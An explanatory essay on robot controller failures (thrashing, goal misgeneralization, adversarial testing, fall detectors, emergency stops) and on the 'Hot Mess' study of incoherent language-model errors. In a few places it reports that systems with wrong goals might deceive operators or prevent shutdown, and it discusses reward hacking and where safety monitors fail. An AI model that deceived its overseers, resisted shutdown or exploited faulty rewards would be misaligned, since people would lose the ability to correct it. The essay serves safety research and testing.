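Other harms do not require a sequence of correct choices. A robot as heavy and strong as an H1 can injure someone without aiming at them. If any large movement near a person is enough to cause harm, random action will soon produce one. For example, if each movement has a one in two chance of passing through the place where somebody is standing, the chance that ten movements all miss is 1 in 1,024.

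Yudkowsky's essay illustrates why it is so easy to cause damage. Someone who mixed up the parts of a car's air conditioner at random would nearly always break it. Few of the possible arrangements of a thing's parts work, so it is easy to break something by chance. Yudkowsky also writes that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer could do humanity little harm, but he is discussing harm on a global scale. The two claims are compatible because wrecking one car takes much less steering than wrecking all of them.

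### Incompetence without randomness

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an incompetent controller rarely acts at random. In the worked example, the controller with a gain of −0.5 drifted in one direction, and its error would be about 146 after 100 steps. If the motor instead pushed at full force in a random direction at every step, the error would typically be about 15. Feedback can reliably drive a system to an extreme state that is not the target of any part of it, as it does here, where the controller's rule still pushes toward zero.

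An adversary can also steer a controller into failure. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat simulated humanoids this way, and a person who wanted to do harm could look for situations in which a machine's controller fails violently.

This also matters for the third premise. Some of the worst outcomes need a long chain of correct steps, but people may already have completed most of them. For example, engineers have already built a chemical plant and filled its tanks, so a controller that opened and closed the valves erratically might release the contents without any plan. Incompetence therefore protects against elaborate harms, but not against those that need only force, access or speed.

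Incompetence usually limits how far the harm spreads. A robot thrashing on a crane endangers the people within reach of its limbs, but it can't hurt somebody in the next room because walking there takes the balance and coordination it has lost. The exception is a failure that occurs in many places at once.

### Many machines with the same policy

Engineers can copy a trained policy onto any number of machines, and the copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots and each has a 1 percent chance of thrashing on a given day, so an average of ten thrash each day. If their failures are independent, the daily number stays fairly close to ten. If the failures all have the same cause, such as a faulty sensor update, there may be 99 quiet days and then one on which all 1,000 robots thrash. An incompetent failure can therefore be very large even if no robot is steering toward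 a harmful outcome.

Copies of a policy with a wrong goal also fail alike, however, and they could keep working toward that goal until someone stopped them. Sharing a policy therefore makes both kinds of failure worse, though it makes little difference to elaborate harms that depend on luck. A thousand machines acting independently at random would find the ten-step sequence in about three and a half minutes, compared with two and a half days for one machine, but identical controllers in identical situations would mostly repeat the same wrong sequence.

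### Whether people notice in time

People notice a thrashing robot at once and can try to cut the power, but a competent system with a wrong goal may look successful for a long time. The CoinRun agent, for example, collected coins throughout training just as an agent with the right goal would have.

Thrashing is easy to notice because it is violent, but many other incompetent failures are harder to notice. If a robot arm closes its gripper on empty air, people may not notice until somebody checks the basket. A classifier's wrong answers have the same format as its right ones.

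Noticing a failure helps only if there is time to act. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a version of their model in which a person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can leave its objective alone, replace it or switch the robot off. They prove that the person can guarantee an improvement by always setting the objective to the attributes that currently matter most, as long as some matter more than others and the robot does not change the world too quickly for people to react. A walking controller easily violates the second condition. If a person needs a quarter of a second to react, a controller that acts fifty times a second takes twelve actions in that time.

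The guarantee also requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices a neglected attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy any amount of something valuable for a tiny gain before the first check. The most a person can guarantee against such a robot is to gain nothing, by switching it off immediately. So in this model, people can supervise a robot with an incomplete objective if it is efficient, but not if it is wasteful. The wasteful robot still increases its proxy, so it is not a model of DeREK, but it is an example of how incompetence can make supervision harder.

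A competent system could be much worse than a flailing one when people try to switch it off. Langosco and colleagues expect that highly advanced systems with wrong goals might deceive their operators or prevent a shutdown. A thrashing robot can also keep people away from its switch, but only by accident, and it would not change its movements to stop someone who approached from the other side.

### What happens as systems improve

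Ngo and colleagues argue that better capabilities affect the two failures differently. Their example is a planner that, like PlaNet, has separate transition and reward models. Improving the transition model would probably make capability failures rarer, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the better predictions also help the planner reach the wrong goal. In that case, an improvement that normally helps a system generalise can be useless or harmful.

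In the ten-step example, suppose the biased reward model favours a harmful state ten choices away, and the planner chooses correctly whenever its transition model is right. If the transition model is right half the time, the planner reaches the harmful state about once in 1,000 attempts. If the transition model improves until it is right 90% of the time, the planner reaches that state in about a third of its attempts.

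A commenter on *2-D Robustness* similarly predicts that, in AI generally, capability failures might go away as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse. Some indirect evidence supports the second part. Hadshar cites a study of agents trained on badly specified goals, in which the more capable agents departed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. The evidence is indirect because those agents were given the wrong reward from the start and so had not misgeneralized a correct one.

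In Ngo and colleagues' example, though, only the transition model improves. Better training can also correct the goal, as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Whether progress makes wrong goals more dangerous therefore depends on whether engineers correct the system's goal as they improve its skills.

Capability failures can become less frequent per robot without doing less harm in total. If a new controller fails half as often and its maker then sells ten times as many robots, there will be five times as many failures. People may also stand closer to a robot that usually works, which would make each failure more likely to hurt someone.

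### Whether developers would deploy such a system

Hadshar's point that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal makes it incompetent is also a reply to the worry about wrong goals. But it does not cover systems that stay competent, such as the CoinRun agent and the planner with the biased reward model, which are the cases that worry Langosco and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues.

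Even when a system with a wrong goal is also incompetent, a test that resembles its training may not reveal the incompetence before release. If REK's policy was an ordinary one for standing or walking, it probably worked well on the floor, which would have been a good reason to use it.

Hadshar describes a case in which a system trained on the wrong target reached real users. Developers trained a healthcare screening system, deployed in 2019, to predict the cost of a patient's care. Less money was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar counts this as specification gaming, since the developers chose cost as the target themselves. But the system predicted cost well, which would have made the mistake harder to notice before release.

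Systems with the more deceptive failure may even be more likely to reach the public. Suppose developers have 100 flawed systems, of which 50 are incompetent in new situations and 50 competently pursue a wrong goal. If testing catches 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, 5 incompetent systems and 35 with wrong goals are released. The percentages are invented, but a larger share of the systems with wrong goals will get through whenever incompetence is easier to spot.

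The record so far suggests that incompetent failures are more dangerous than goal misgeneralization. DeREK's probable capability failure brought down a crane, but in 2023 Hadshar knew of no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. This is weak evidence about future systems, because all the examples she found came from demonstrations, which gave the systems little opportunity to do serious harm.

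## What the failure implies for testing and for stopping a machine safely

A walking policy can pass hundreds of tests on a floor and still thrash the first time somebody starts it in the air. Careful testers can miss this, because their tests measure the failure rate only in the conditions they chose.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

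(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure rate is about 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 5 percent, and a higher failure rate makes that chance lower. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 such trials would lower it to 0.1 percent.

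The bound holds only if the trials have the same mix of conditions as later use. Suppose that in one start in 1,000 a cable has caught the robot's foot, and that the robot always fails when this happens. If the testers draw their starts at random from real use, the chance that 300 starts include no such case is 0.999^300, or 74 percent. With 3,000 starts, it is still about 5 percent. But if the testers never start the robot in the air, they will miss any failure that happens only there, however many trials they run.

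The resulting error can be large. If users start their robot on a crane one time in ten and the policy always thrashes there, it fails in at least 10 percent of starts. Testers who worked only on the floor could still correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent.

Even with the right mix, rare failures require a lot of testing to detect. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which a single crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth selling. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles.

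### What each failure demands of a test

A capability failure appears once somebody tests the condition that causes it. If Liv's explanation is right, one trial on a sturdier crane, with nobody nearby, would have revealed DeREK's problem. Testers looking for such failures therefore need to vary the conditions more than they need to repeat the same trial.

Suppose testers list 50 kinds of situation and try each one six times, for a total of 300 trials. If the controller always fails in one kind, they will see it on the first try, even if that kind makes up only one in 1,000 starts in real use. If it fails half the time, the chance that they see no failure in six tries is 1/64. Repeated tries matter more for systems whose output varies by chance, such as language models.

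The ways people handle the machine are a good source for the list of situations to test. People hang it up, carry it, lay it on a bench and restart it after a fall. But the testers can no longer calculate an overall failure rate from the 300 trials unless they also know how often each situation occurs, and any situation missing from the list remains untested.

Varying the test conditions in this way can fail to reveal that a robot has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a simulated building where the right door always has a green sign and is always nearest the lift. The robot may have learned to go to the address, to the sign or to the door nearest the lift. Testers could change the lighting, the floor and the weight of the parcel, and the robot would still arrive at the right door every time. To find out which goal it has learned, they have to put the sign and the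 address on different doors, neither of them nearest the lift, just as researchers had to move the coin in CoinRun.

Testers can catch a proxy without guessing it exactly, but only if it depends on something they thought to vary. For example, if they assign the address and the sign to ten doors independently, a robot that follows the sign goes to the wrong door in nine runs out of ten. They also need to record where the robot went, because this robot would get a perfect score on a test that counts only falls and collisions.

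### Searching for failures

Most random trials test easy situations. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, looked for a way to pick the hard ones. They used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and each episode started from a randomly drawn standing pose. After about 300,000 training episodes, the controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the training would still have a 6 or 7 percent chance of finding no falls, and a test of 30,000 episodes would have about a 75 percent chance of finding none.

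Earlier in its training, the same controller had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used these early falls to train a second network, which predicts from the starting pose how likely a fall is. To test the finished controller, they drew many poses at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. They did this for five controllers. In the median case, the search found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took about an hour and a quarter, including training the second network, whereas random testing would have taken about three days.

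A search like this makes falls look far more common than they are, but testers can correct for that. If the search picks a pose ten times as often as random testing would, a fall from that pose counts as a tenth of a fall. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability, while random testing needed 510,000.

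Of 50 versions of the humanoid's controller, 36 never fell during the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among them. The guided tests exposed the weak ones and led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that a finished controller fails in ways related to its earlier failures. It also draws its poses from the training distribution, so it could not have found out what happens on a crane unless someone had added cranes to the simulation. A simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused falls during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one controller, which had learned to cope with those starts.

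In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues searched for bad sequences of events instead of bad starting poses. They trained a second network, the adversary, to disturb a walking four-legged robot called ANYmal, and rewarded the adversary when the robot fell. The first target was a simple walking controller with inputs much like those on Morgenstein's list. In simulation, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

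Shi and colleagues also ran four standard push tests with the same force limit. In one of them, a push of maximum strength came from a random direction every two seconds. None of the four tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary brought the robot down every time. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. That was probably true for random pushes, but the adversary could observe the robot's state and time each push for a moment when the robot was badly placed to absorb it.

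People were not much better than the standard tests at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its steering commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and three of them succeeded.

The second target was a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win an underground robot race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Shi and colleagues allowed only small disturbances: errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's sense of its own tilt and heading, misleading speed commands of up to half a metre per second, and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. In simulation, the robot fell only when at least two kinds of disturbance were combined, and any two were enough.

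On a real ANYmal, the false orientation readings and the commands were enough to make the robot lose its balance, and the researchers stopped the test before it hit the ground. When they kept the orientation errors within 2 degrees, it stayed up. Errors of almost 3 degrees occur naturally, even on a flat indoor floor, so the size of the disturbance was realistic. The sequence was less realistic, because natural errors don't come in the order most likely to make the robot fall. The experiment shows that errors of a realistic size can make the robot fail, but not how often this would happen by chance.

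Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller with the adversary present in 5 percent of the runs. The new version withstood orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and followed its commands about as well as before. But this kind of retraining fixes only the weakness that somebody has found. In another experiment, they trained a controller only with pushes from roughly the front and back. The first adversary learned to push it over to the left, and after retraining, a second adversary pushed it over to the right. Shi and colleagues do not guarantee that their method finds every weakness.

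A well-timed sequence of small disturbances also toppled a simulated robot whose controller computes its movements from equations instead of using a trained network, so this sensitivity is not unique to neural networks.

Designers of a search also have to decide what counts as a failure. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the walking controller's training score, it did not learn to make the robot fall. An adversary rewarded for falls would likewise miss the delivery robot that walks steadily to the wrong door. To find that failure, the designers would have to reward the adversary for situations in which the robot easily reaches a door but the parcel belongs at another.

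Later work has moved from four-legged robots to humanoids. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to humanoid motion skills. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid to keep its momentum and ground contact close to those in computed reference movements, even after a push. It measures robustness by the strongest push that the robot survives in 80 percent of trials, so the robot still falls in one trial in five at that strength. The paper reports a value 16.7 percent higher than the best earlier method in its comparison, and a 47.9 percent drop in recovery time. These are useful gains against typical pushes, but the measure resembles the standard tests that ANYmal passed.

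### Protection while the robot runs

Because no test covers every condition, engineers also need safeguards that work during use. The simplest is to check the load on the feet before starting. A 35-kilogram G1 presses on the floor with about 340 newtons when it stands and almost none when it hangs. Even without foot sensors, the robot could estimate the load from knee torque, since bent knees have to produce torque to hold up the body. Software could block a walking policy from starting if the feet carry less than, say, 80 percent of the robot's weight.

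Such a check would have prevented DeREK's accident if Liv's account is right. It might not have stopped the factory robot, whose feet were probably on the floor and whose tether may have been slack at first. It also wouldn't help if somebody lifted a robot that was already walking. A check that keeps running would have to tolerate jumps, in which both feet leave the ground. A jump of 30 centimetres lasts about half a second, so the software could treat a full second without load on the feet as a sign that something is holding the robot up, although the policy would have sent 50 commands by then.

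Limits on torque and speed make a failure less violent but don't prevent it. In the worked example, the controller with a gain of 1.5 swung between 1.6 and −2.9 when its action could not exceed 3. With a limit of 1, it would swing between 0.7 and −0.8. The lower limit also slows normal operation. With a gain of 0.5, the controller removes an error of 2 in two steps when the limit is 3, but needs four when the limit is 1. A standing robot that responds too slowly to a stumble falls over, so a limit low enough to make thrashing harmless may also leave the robot unable to catch itself. Engineers could still use low limits when they test new software on a robot hanging from a crane, because it cannot fall.

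### Detecting a failure before or as it happens

A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs or for signs of a coming failure. The first kind compares what the robot senses with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference is large. It may react late on a crane, where the first readings can look ordinary. It also raises false alarms when an unfamiliar situation is harmless. *SAFE* (2025) makes this objection for robot arms meant to handle new tasks, because an arm may succeed at a task it has never seen.

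The detector in *SAFE* is of the second kind. It reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and scores how likely the current attempt is to fail. The researchers train it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and test it on others. One measure of its quality is the chance that it scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, which would be 50 percent for random guessing. On new tasks in simulation, the better of two versions averaged 78 percent, compared with 74 percent for the best earlier method.

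On new tasks with a real robot arm, given one failed and one successful attempt chosen at random, none of the detection methods would correctly identify the failure more than 64 percent of the time. Some alarms came only after the arm had frozen or dropped the object.

Like a clean test record, the alarm threshold is based on familiar tasks and may be unreliable on new ones. The researchers set it so that at most a chosen percentage of successful attempts trigger a false alarm. This limit is mathematically guaranteed only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold, so the guarantee no longer holds on a new task. The researchers also leave open whether the method carries over to other kinds of robot, and they did not test any that have to balance.

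*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that predicts falls in a humanoid robot. The researchers disturbed a simulated G1 as it walked, using pushes, slips, obstacles, sensor noise, delays and altered joint stiffness, and collected about 82,000 runs. They used these runs to train a small network to recognise, from tilt and joint movement, when a fall has become unavoidable. The detector gives 0.41 seconds of warning on average and wrongly reports a fall in 0.06 percent of stable states. A more sensitive setting gives 0.70 seconds of warning but raises the false alarm rate to 0.16 percent.

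The detector checks the robot 50 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. They probably are not, because the data come from disturbed walking and most errors should occur when the robot is close to falling. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms in controlled push experiments with a real G1, but they did not report how the detector performs over days of ordinary work.

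The detector must be retrained for a walking controller with a different gait, and its training data include no hanging robots. Like a walking controller, it also gets tilt and joint angles from the robot's own sensors. Two safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent. But if a faulty tilt sensor gives wrong readings to both the controller and the detector, the detector may add almost no protection.

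### Switching to a fallback

Once a detector raises an alarm, something has to take over. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), from Google, describes a four-legged robot that learned new gaits on real ground. One policy was learning and could make mistakes. When the robot's body sank too low or tilted too far, a second policy, trained to regain stability as quickly as possible, took control. The software then predicted the robot's movement with a simplified model and returned control to the first policy only if all the predicted states were safe.

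The robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling, but it fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonal legs. As it learned the energy-saving gait, the share of time the recovery policy was in control dropped from 20 percent to almost zero. In the balancing task, that share dropped only from about 82.5 to 67.5 percent.

An engineer can read the switching rule, which is an advantage, but Yang notes that the team tuned parts of it by hand and that its theoretical analysis ignores uncertainty in the model. The arrangement would probably fail on a robot hanging from a crane, because a fallback gives little protection if it depends on the same assumption as the controller it replaces. A hanging robot can be upright and at a normal height, so the rule would not trigger at first. If the flailing then tilted the body far enough, control would pass to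 a recovery policy that had also learned to push against the ground, and the model would predict movements as if the robot had a floor under it.

Damping does not depend on what the policy has learned. The software sets the stiffness *Kp* in the torque formula to almost zero and keeps *Kd*, so the motors resist movement without pulling the joints toward a target position. In this mode, a hanging robot would swing a little and come to rest, while a standing robot would sink to the ground.

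### Why cutting the power is not simply safe

A machine that has to balance cannot simply stop moving. If a rigid rod 1.8 metres long, the height of an H1, topples from upright, its tip hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. A limp robot would fold as it fell, so its head would probably land more slowly, but its 47 kilograms would still come down on whatever was beside it.

Meng and colleagues compared ways of responding to an unavoidable fall in more than 5,000 simulated cases. Their results are averages, and individual falls varied widely.

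| Response | Peak contact force (newtons) | Peak joint torque (newton-metres) | Contact with protected parts, such as the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller keeps running | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Robot holds a standing pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| Learned falling | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

Leaving the walking controller on was the worst choice by every measure in the table. Damping, the option closest to cutting the power, was better, but the robot still hit its head or another protected part in about half of the falls. The learned policy turns the torso, braces with the elbows and keeps the head and hands away from the ground. On a real G1, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse 22 percent lower than with damping. This policy works only on flat or nearly flat ground, and they expect stairs and ledges to need cameras and further training.

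Other groups have trained similar reflexes. Popular Science describes a test robot at Disney Research in Zurich that fell thousands of times in simulation and earned a reward for softer landings. The researchers then tripped the real robot with a stick for a day, and it showed no visible damage. The policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to form a triangle with the upper arm, which distributes the force of the impact, and to spread the legs so that the body drops lower before it lands.

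Learned falling needs power and working motors, so an emergency stop that cuts the power also disables it. Padding works without power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a test of soft protectors in which researchers cut a robot's power in the middle of a dance. The researchers also trained the robot to fall onto its padding, but they say this training will need larger and more varied data to work across different situations.

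All of these methods mainly protect the robot, and a stop that is best for the hardware could be worse for a bystander. A policy that lands on the elbows to protect an expensive head is not trained to avoid a person standing there unless its designers add that to the reward and give it a way to sense the person.

The danger of cutting power also depends on the robot's position. DeREK was hanging from a crane and the robot in Beijing was lying on its back, so neither had far to fall, and an immediate power cut would have been close to harmless, at least while the crane held. A power cut does the most damage when a robot is standing and balancing well. A stop function could damp a hanging or lying robot at once and let a standing one crouch or fall under control before it loses power. But the software needs accurate sensor data to choose correctly, and a failed sensor may be the reason for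 the stop. People nearby would therefore still need a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the software.

Operators also need to be able to reach the stop control. A switch on the robot's back is of little use while the limbs are swinging, and a stop command sent by radio fails if the connection does, which may be partly why the operators in Beijing had trouble powering down their robot. One remedy is a fallback that starts automatically when the robot has received no signal from the remote control for a set time. If the fallback is damping, a walking robot will fall whenever the signal is lost for that long. If the fallback is to stop and stand still, it relies on a balance controller, which cannot help a robot that is already on its back.

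### Standards for balancing robots

Manufacturers do not yet have a finished international standard for settling these trade-offs in robots that balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, still under review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and that one of the main difficulties is designing safety systems for machines that can lose their stability.

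National bodies are preparing to adopt the resulting standard. The European project started on 9 January 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN, and the German one on 2 March, according to DIN's *Robotics*. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out that until a standard exists, users carry the risk of injury and damage from falls. It lists ISO 26058-1 as another standard that should help.

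A standard can require a manufacturer to provide and test a stop function, but it cannot list every condition in which a trained controller fails. ISO 25785-1 will also leave out many places where people meet these robots, because the draft's scope is industrial environments. DIN's summary lists further exclusions, including extreme climates, underground use and climbing vertical surfaces. Robot fights, festivals and trade fairs do not obviously fall within the scope, so the factory robot is the only one of the three thrashing robots that is clearly a candidate for coverage.

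## Incoherent errors in language models

A language model that fails at a task may fail the same way every time or differently on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly to measure how much of their error is of each kind, and how the mixture changes as models improve and tasks get longer. They expect consistent failures from a model with a wrong goal and inconsistent ones from a model pursuing no goal.

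### The hot mess theory

The idea goes back to an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, which questioned an unstated premise in a common argument about dangerous AI. The premise is that a machine far more intelligent than people will also be far more coherent, and will pursue one well-defined goal in everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, have shifting goals and often undermine themselves. He wrote that when language models misbehaved, the misbehaviour depended on chance and on small details of the wording, and almost never came from a clear goal of their own. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

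He tested it with a survey of 14 acquaintances who had studied neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

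Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. His raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because people understand fewer of its actions.

Less coherent agents can also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies half of it gets 5, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only a fifth gets 20. A commenter in the discussion thread *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that the essay's argument seems to need the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is doubtful,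 since people do a great deal of harm to simpler animals.

A footnote in the essay restates the theory in terms of bias and variance, two quantities statisticians use to divide up error. The 2026 paper based a measurement on this restatement.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose that a system attempts the same task many times, and that each outcome is a number with a known target. The error is the average squared distance between the outcomes and the target. It splits exactly into two parts:

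error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the distance between the average outcome and the target. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the single outcomes and their own average. Hägele and colleagues then define

error-incoherence = variance / error

which runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the deviations cancel out on average. Four imaginary systems with a target of 0 show how it behaves:

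| Outcomes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 in 99 attempts out of 100, otherwise 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0396 | 0.99 |

The first two systems are equally far off but differ in how consistent their errors are. The system in the last row makes the same mistake every time it fails, yet its incoherence is almost 1 because the calculation also includes its successful attempts.

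When a test can only be passed or failed, and a model's code passes it with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the incoherence is *p*. Over a set of equally weighted tests, the incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the models for the probability that each answer was correct, and compared those probabilities with the ideal of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. One version of the measure uses squared differences, as above. With four options, a model that always assigns all its probability to the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, while one that assigns it all to a randomly chosen answer each time gets 0.5, because its average probabilities are still far from the ideal. The paper's main results use a version based on the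 logarithms of the probabilities, which shows similar trends.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. All of these count as reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were among the leading models in the summer of 2025, when the research took place, but their developers have since replaced them. The tasks came from four sources:

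- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions;
- MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from which the researchers used 5,700;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 repair tasks in real software, where a model could exchange up to 250 messages with a computer;
- questions about safety, for instance whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives.

Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers placed ten different sets of example questions before the real question and collected three answers with each set. The variance therefore includes the model's sensitivity to the surrounding text as well as the randomness in its word choice.

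Across all these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Questions that took longer were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy hardly differed between the two halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. The result was similar for SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

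A larger reasoning budget, which users can set when they call the model, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

In one of the most variable cases among the safety questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected. They also removed the answer options from the safety questions, converted the free-text replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how widely the lists were scattered. With few exceptions, the scatter grew with the length of the reasoning. Open questions of this kind have no single correct reply, so this experiment measures variance but not bias.

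Larger models made fewer errors, but size had a mixed effect on how incoherent those errors were. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the easiest groups and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest group, though the trend on the hardest group was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

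A model's bias and variance can both fall while its incoherence rises. If the squared bias fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.2 to 0.1, the total error would drop by two thirds, but the incoherence would rise from a third to a half. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

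### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

In these tests nobody can look up what a model was aiming at. Hägele and colleagues therefore built a small task in which the right objective was known exactly. They used a bowl-shaped mathematical function of four variables,

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

where *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A hand-written algorithm walked downhill toward *b* in steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of these walks and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. The networks have the same basic design as language models and write out each number digit by digit.

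The trained networks then ran on their own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger networks' remaining errors were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

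The training method may explain part of this. The networks were trained only on positions from the algorithm's paths, so they share the weakness of Ross and Bagnell's imitators. A network trained to recover from its own mistakes might show less variance at the end of a long path.

### Averaging, and the problem of wrong rewards

Variance is easier to remove than bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of *E*. The variance fell as 1/*E*, as expected from theory, and the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging four answers reduces the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 0.03. But an agent acting in the world often cannot repeat an action from the same starting point and average the results.

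Hägele and colleagues expect that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an important exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. The paper divides bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from the intended one

Better training reduces the first part as well as the variance, but not the second part, because even a perfectly trained system does what it is rewarded for. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious faults in the reward. Where the reward is faulty, they worry that the second part would come to dominate the error as models improve. They therefore place relatively more importance on research into reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

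### RobertM's objections and the authors' replies

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, replied to the paper in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM accepts that the researchers could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length, but disputes nearly every conclusion they drew from it.

One complaint is that readers will take "incoherence" to mean confused or aimless behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM sees no reason to rule out that such a model would coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

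RobertM also calls the paper's summary of its scaling results selective, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. The main exceptions were the synthetic optimizer and the Gemma models on the hardest questions, and the other increases in incoherence looked like noise. In RobertM's view, bias on these tasks also has little to do with misalignment. A small network that misses the bottom of the bowl is unable to get there, which is different from being inclined to go somewhere else. If so, the experiments are almost no evidence about highly capable systems that have the ability and choose to use it badly.

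The researchers accepted part of this. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, which is distinct from a model's error rate and from whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and the team later revised the paper and the accompanying blog post. They changed the post's claim that scale does not imply "supercoherence" to the narrower claim that scale does not imply more coherent errors.

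In a longer reply, an author defended the substance, pointing out that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three settings that tested the effect of intelligence. But those two were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the synthetic optimizer, and the third, which used actual language models, gave mixed results. The author also thought a model with much more variance than bias would be preferable, because its unwanted behaviour would be less likely to add up across copies and over time.

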